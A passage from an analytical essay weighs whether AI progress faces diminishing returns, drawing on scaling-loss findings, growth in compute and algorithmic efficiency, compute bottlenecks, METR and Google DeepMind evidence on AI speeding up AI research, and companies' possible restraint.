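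Language models raise the same question. Developers measure what a model has learned from text by its pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. In 2020 Kaplan and other researchers, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a tenfold increase in training compute lowered the loss by only about 11%. That isn't necessarily a poor return, because the loss is also a logarithm, based on the probabilities that the model gives to the correct words, and the percentage alone doesn't measure how much more the model can do. Kaplan now describes the loss as an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

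Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same increase in capability, as degrees on a thermometer do for temperature. He concludes that without such a measure, we can't say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". If he is right, Thorstad's argument from linear gains is inconclusive, and so are claims that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent.

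Superintelligence is achievable if AI can pass a particular level of intelligence at a cost someone can pay, so answering the question does not require a perfect scale for measuring intelligence. Linear growth eventually passes any fixed level. Chess programs passed the world champion through steady gains in rating, which required exponentially more computing power, but that power was also becoming exponentially cheaper.

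### Whether the inputs can keep growing

If linear gains require exponential inputs, AI can keep improving only as long as the inputs keep growing. Of the three parts of effective compute, investment is the least sustainable. If it kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, a company that spent $100 billion this year would be spending nearly $10 trillion a year five years from now, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China.

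Hardware and algorithms could keep improving even if investment stopped rising. Together they multiply effective compute by four each year, so it would still grow tenfold in about 20 months, compared with one year now. If algorithms also stopped improving, hardware alone would take nearly six years to produce the same growth. Each of these changes would slow AI progress without stopping it, though hardware can't improve forever either.

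Estimates of algorithmic progress vary a lot. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. A newer estimate for modern AI models is sixfold a year. Over ten years, a threefold annual improvement would reduce the computing power needed to match a given system by a factor of about 59,000, and a sixfold one by a factor of about 60 million. Most of the gains came from many small improvements, which is mildly encouraging for future progress because developers haven't had to wait for rare breakthroughs.

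Kaplan said in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If so, a shortage of chips or money might slow AI less than the huge investments suggest. His claim also counts against Thorstad's suggestion that algorithms may already be close to the best possible. However, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers have to test new methods by training models, so finding more efficient algorithms may itself require more chips.

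According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the institute's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. The faster progress doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because companies were also spending much more, and rapidly rising effort may have hidden the growing difficulty, as with Moore's law.

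### Computing power as a bottleneck

Suppose a company has enough chips for a hundred experiments a day. Replacing its thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers would produce many more ideas, but the company could still test only a hundred of them a day. The AI researchers might choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but at some point most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

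The growth equation for AI researchers leaves this problem out, because computing power appears in it only as a way of running more researchers. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily extra researchers could make up for a lack of computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

The answer depended on how they counted experiments. In their basic model, researchers and computing power were substitutes, so a company could do more with the same chips by adding researchers. Their other model accounted for the growing size of the leading AI systems, which means realistic experiments need more computing power. In that model, researchers and computing power were of little use without each other. With data on only four companies, it is hard to tell which model is better.

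If the second is right, research on a fixed number of chips has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers a company has. This would make a rapid intelligence explosion from better software alone unlikely, but it wouldn't create a ceiling on ability. As Ord notes, if the speed of improvement has a maximum, *A* approaches a sloping straight line, not a flat one. Companies could also speed up research by adding chips.

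### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this question. It estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

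The figure is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed depending on how one analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Most of the tests had clear answers, so the figure may not apply to open-ended work. METR also only tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This finding is the most relevant to Thorstad's argument, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. METR states that the company removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Even a complete analysis would cover only a short period, which by Ord's argument can't show what later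 returns will be.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had passed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company defines this as progress that is plausibly caused by AI and twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. In Ord's terms, that would require successive rounds of improvement to keep getting shorter or more productive, and a single doubling of speed doesn't show that they will.

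Public records show less dramatic progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, looked for changes in the pace of several kinds of discovery. The discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had clearly sped up, but the improvement of algorithms had not. This was true even in two series where AI had contributed to the records, nanoGPT (training a small language model) and CIFAR-10 (training a program to recognize images). The note calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", because earlier in 2026 researchers had used a simple model to improve on the best known solutions to all five optimization problems they tried.

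One possible explanation is that people had already made most of the easy improvements to these small, heavily studied problems, which would fit Thorstad's picture of a pond with few fish left. Another is that companies keep their best methods secret, so public records miss much of the progress.

In October 2026, *Decrypt* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

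A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). AI now helps the lab's researchers design models, produce training data and find errors. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

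The two statements may be compatible. If research is getting harder, AI could be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress at its usual speed, as the growing number of researchers did for Moore's law. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing more recent changes, since the lab released three more models after Argon. Either way, Google's figures are a reason not to assume that Anthropic's experience is typical. They are evidence that progress has not accelerated rapidly so far, but they don't indicate that it is about to stop.

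### Routes that nobody takes

Developers could know how to build superintelligence, be able to afford it, and still not do it. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Engineers know how to build such aircraft, but airlines haven't found them worth the cost.

AI companies could make a similar choice. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions racing to build the largest and most capable models may not be the best way to attract customers. If cheaper models can do most of the work that people will pay for, companies might stop funding the next step long before they become unable to afford it. Diminishing returns would make this more likely, because each step would cost more for the same gain.

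Some leaders of AI companies also want to slow AI development for safety reasons. Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, one of these is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, a company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

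A century without superintelligence could mean that developers tried and failed or that they decided not to try.

As better algorithms make training cheaper, more groups can afford to continue when the largest companies stop, which makes restraint harder to maintain. backslashN argues that many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large collections of chips, and that this may not work if developers can train leading models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.
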